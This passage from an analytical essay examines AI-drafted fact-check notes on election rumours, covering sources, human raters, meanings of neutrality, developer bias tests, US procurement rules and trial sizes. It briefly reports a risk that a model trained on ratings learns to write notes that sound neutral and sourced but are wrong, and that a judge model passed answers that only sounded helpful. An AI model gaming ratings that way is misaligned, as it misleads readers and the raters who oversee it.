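Rephrasing also seems to have changed what the headlines claimed, although the instructions forbade adding or removing facts. Conservative raters said a factual claim had changed in 38% of their judgments of rephrased headlines and 24% of those of word-swapped ones. "Viewed as permitting discrimination" is a weaker claim than "is a license to discriminate", so some of the extra trust may have come from weakening the claim. That may improve an opinion headline, but it would defeat the purpose of a correction. A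 note saying that "some officials dispute" the Pratt rumour would offend fewer people than one saying that every update contained votes for him, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the rumour is false. The assistant should leave out remarks about the poster's motives and state the fact plainly. Feroz and Kunst tested headlines and measured trust, so whether this would help a correction change beliefs is still a guess.

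An assistant's sources can also make it look partisan. All the systems that Singh and colleagues tested cited credible websites that leaned somewhat left on average. Adding a right-wing outlet to every note wouldn't solve this, because the outlet may not have covered the story. It is probably better to cite the original record first, and then someone from the side spreading the rumour who confirms the record. In the Pratt case, these would be the county's results and the US attorney's statement. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Among X notes that cited a fact-checker, raters approved more of those by right-leaning writers.

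Such sources take time to find and often don't exist. DiResta recalls that in 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which was in touch with local election officials, ran a Rumor Control website that quickly explained viral allegations. Trump fired the agency's head, Chris Krebs. If an assistant relies on one official source, that source may close, or trust in it may change with the government.

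### Who sees the note, and who approves it

Context on request is fast and doesn't bother people who don't want it. But it helps only those who ask, and they can choose an AI whose politics they like. A note attached to the post shows everyone the same text, but people resent unnecessary notes and may take a missing note as a sign that the post is true. A platform could combine the two by attaching a short note and inviting readers to ask the assistant questions about it. Probably few would ask, but those who did could raise their own objections, as people did in the debunking dialogues.

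Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argue that AI should write notes but only people should rate them, because trust in Community Notes comes from who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. Several of these researchers work on Community Notes at X, and they don't test the claim. In Drolsbach and colleagues' follow-up experiment, telling readers that the community had judged a post misleading didn't raise trust on average. A better reason for keeping human raters is that they stop mistakes from reaching readers, such as the AI note that misdated the video of the Boston protest.

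Waiting for raters leaves many notes without a verdict. In Singh and colleagues' collection of notes on US political posts, about 92% never got enough ratings from different sides. Li and colleagues expect AI to lengthen the queue of notes waiting for ratings. They also warn that a model trained on ratings may learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, or settle into one bland, inoffensive style, and that volunteers may lose interest in writing notes.

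They suggest two ways to save raters' time. One is to have two AIs argue for and against a note, so that raters can see its weak points without doing all the research. The other is to reuse an approved note when the same claim appears in another post. Reuse should suit elections because, as DiResta points out, the same stories about dead voters and destroyed ballots return every cycle. However, the places and details change, and a note matched to the wrong post would look approved even though raters had never judged it for that post.

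DiResta also distinguishes rumours about a new event from claims about fixed rules, such as when polling places close. An assistant could publish corrections about fixed rules at once, with a link to the official page, and leave the rumours to raters. This still carries some risk, because the chatbots that Full Fact tested sometimes gave outdated rules. A developer can have a person review drafts before raters see them, as DiResta does with her bot, but one person can't represent both parties.

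When the evidence is thin, the assistant should not write a note. Rumours sometimes turn out to be true, and an AI can't go to the counting room to check. The drawback is that the rumour goes unanswered while it is spreading fastest. A chatbot has to give some answer, and a vague "unsure" can do harm, as some of ChatGPT's hedged answers seemed to in 2023. It would be safer to say what is known and what would settle the question. Before anyone had checked the Pratt rumour, an assistant could have said that the screenshot showed a page that was still being updated and that the county publishes the totals.

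### Naming the AI and admitting mistakes

A plain AI label seems to do little harm on average, but the name Grok split readers by party. Hiding an assistant's maker might therefore make it a little more persuasive at first. But someone will eventually find out, as DiResta did with X's own note writers, and readers may then hear about it from a politician who presents it as a scandal. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party cut ChatGPT's influence by 28%. Naming the model and its maker from the start, next to a description of who approved the note, is probably better. Nobody has compared early disclosure with later exposure, so this is a judgement about which does less damage.

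The assistant should also correct its mistakes publicly and tell the people who saw the wrong note, even though this will probably lose it some trust, as it did the CBC. Quietly deleting a bad note would avoid that loss only until a screenshot circulated. A public list of errors would give critics examples to cite, but if it recorded which party each error had hurt, readers could see whether the mistakes favored one party.

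### Three meanings of neutral

People who ask for a neutral assistant may want any of three things:

- **Equal treatment.** The assistant applies the same standard of evidence to like claims, whichever side makes them.
- **Equal numbers.** It corrects each party equally often.
- **Acceptance.** It shows only the notes that people in both parties find fair.

Suppose that after an election, supporters of party A write four posts claiming that voting machines switched votes, and supporters of party B write eight. Hand counts have disproved all twelve. Suppose also that A's supporters would approve three-quarters of the notes on their own side's posts, B's supporters would approve a quarter, and both would approve every note on the other side's posts.

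| Rule | Notes on A's posts | Notes on B's posts | False posts without a note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal treatment | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Equal numbers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Acceptance | 3 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 7 |

Suppose party B's supporters post twice as many false claims as party A's. If the assistant applies the same standard to every post, B gets twice as many notes, which its supporters will call bias. If it gives each party the same number of notes, half of B's false posts go uncorrected, and a party could lower its chance of correction by posting more falsehoods. If it adds only notes that both sides accept, A gets more notes than B in this example, despite posting half as many false claims, because A's supporters are readier to accept correction. X's bridging algorithm is closest to this last rule.

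Of the three, equal treatment is the best rule for deciding what to correct, because it is the only one that depends on whether a claim is true. A developer can test it by giving the assistant pairs of claims that are identical except for the party and checking that it responds the same way to both. But people disagree about which claims are alike. A Democrat's exaggeration about voter suppression and a Republican's about voter fraud may seem equivalent to one reader and not to another.

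The other two measures are still useful as warnings. A large gap in the number of notes is a reason to audit the assistant, though it doesn't prove bias. If one party rejects most of the notes on its own side, the developer should check the wording and sources before concluding that those readers are unreachable.

### How developers and the US government define even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a version of equal treatment, but they test how chatbots discuss politics and not how they correct facts.

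OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model then scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
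- refusing political questions without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including those about recipes and code, show signs of political bias. If one answer in a hundred were political, the rate among political answers could be as high as 1%. More importantly for context notes, the test leaves out web search, so it doesn't cover how ChatGPT chooses sources.

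Anthropic gives a model two requests from opposite sides, for example to argue for and against voter ID laws, and compares the answers. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the test set covers 60 broad categories and nine task types. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which applies the same grading rules, explains that an AI judge rates each pair for even-handedness, and each answer for how far it complies and how much it hedges. If a model argues readily for one side but adds caveats for the other, the two answers get different hedging scores. Models' political neutrality also shifts with the language of the prompt, according to that study's full title.

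Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) says the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal "depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%. Equal depth suits questions of value, such as whether to require voter ID, but it would be a mistake on the Pratt rumour, where one side is wrong.

A high score also doesn't mean that readers will see a model as neutral. In November 2025 Grok 4 scored 96% on this test, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), yet Americans who read leading models' answers that year judged Grok's to be among the most left-leaning. They may have been reacting to the answers' conclusions, which a comparison of depth and hedging could miss. The choice of judge also matters. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade answers to a sample of 250 prompts, it sometimes passed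 answers that sounded helpful but hadn't done what the prompt asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two principles for the language models the US government buys. Agencies apply them under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means being a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

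In practice, the rules mostly require documentation. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as prompt pairs on political topics, and for the model's instructions for handling unclear evidence. The memo sets no passing score, but a vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

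Agencies are still putting this into contracts. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon issued template wording for its buyers and said compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed that contractors ensure a model is "developed and monitored" under the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of that draft. The final clause took effect on October 19 and is meant to safeguard government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

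The federal standard covers only what agencies buy, so it doesn't apply to notes on X or Meta's platforms. A company could still advertise that its assistant meets the standard. That might reassure some Republicans, but Democrats may be less impressed because the standard comes from an order about "woke AI".

### How many people a trial needs

None of these standards requires a developer to show that its assistant works equally well for both parties. Doing so takes a much larger trial than showing that the assistant works at all.

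Suppose a developer recruits equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, shows half of each group a false post with a note and the other half the same post without one, and measures belief. The aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. With effects measured in standard deviations, the total number of people needed is roughly:

average effect: 4 × 7.85 ÷ (effect)²

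difference between the parties: 16 × 7.85 ÷ (difference)²

If the note lowers belief by 0.4 standard deviations on average, the trial needs 4 × 7.85 ÷ 0.16, or about 200 people, where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. If the effect is 0.5 in one party and 0.3 in the other, the difference is 0.2, and detecting it takes 16 × 7.85 ÷ 0.04, or about 3,100 people. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed, and the number quadruples again because the trial has to compare two effects, each measured on only half of the people.

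In a trial of 200 people, the margin of error on the difference between the parties is about ±0.55 standard deviations, which is larger than the note's whole effect. The trial would detect the 0.2 difference only about one time in nine. So even if a small study finds no significant difference by party, the assistant may still work much better for one side. Showing that the two effects are within 0.2 of each other would take about 3,400 people, even if the effects were exactly equal. If the real effects are half as large, which is plausible for a short note, a trial needs four times as many people for the same relative precision.

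Having each person judge several posts makes a trial's estimates much more precise. Feroz and Kunst's 348 participants each rated ten headlines, some original and some rephrased, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings with one another. Their margin of error on the party difference in trust was only 0.16 points, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. With one headline per person, they would have needed about 7,000 people for the same precision. But more ratings per person don't make up for having only ten headlines, all from one outlet. People who see several notes may also change how they judge the posts without notes, and a trial in which everybody sees notes can't measure whether the notes lower trust in the annotator. That requires a separate group that sees no notes, and enough people to compare the parties.
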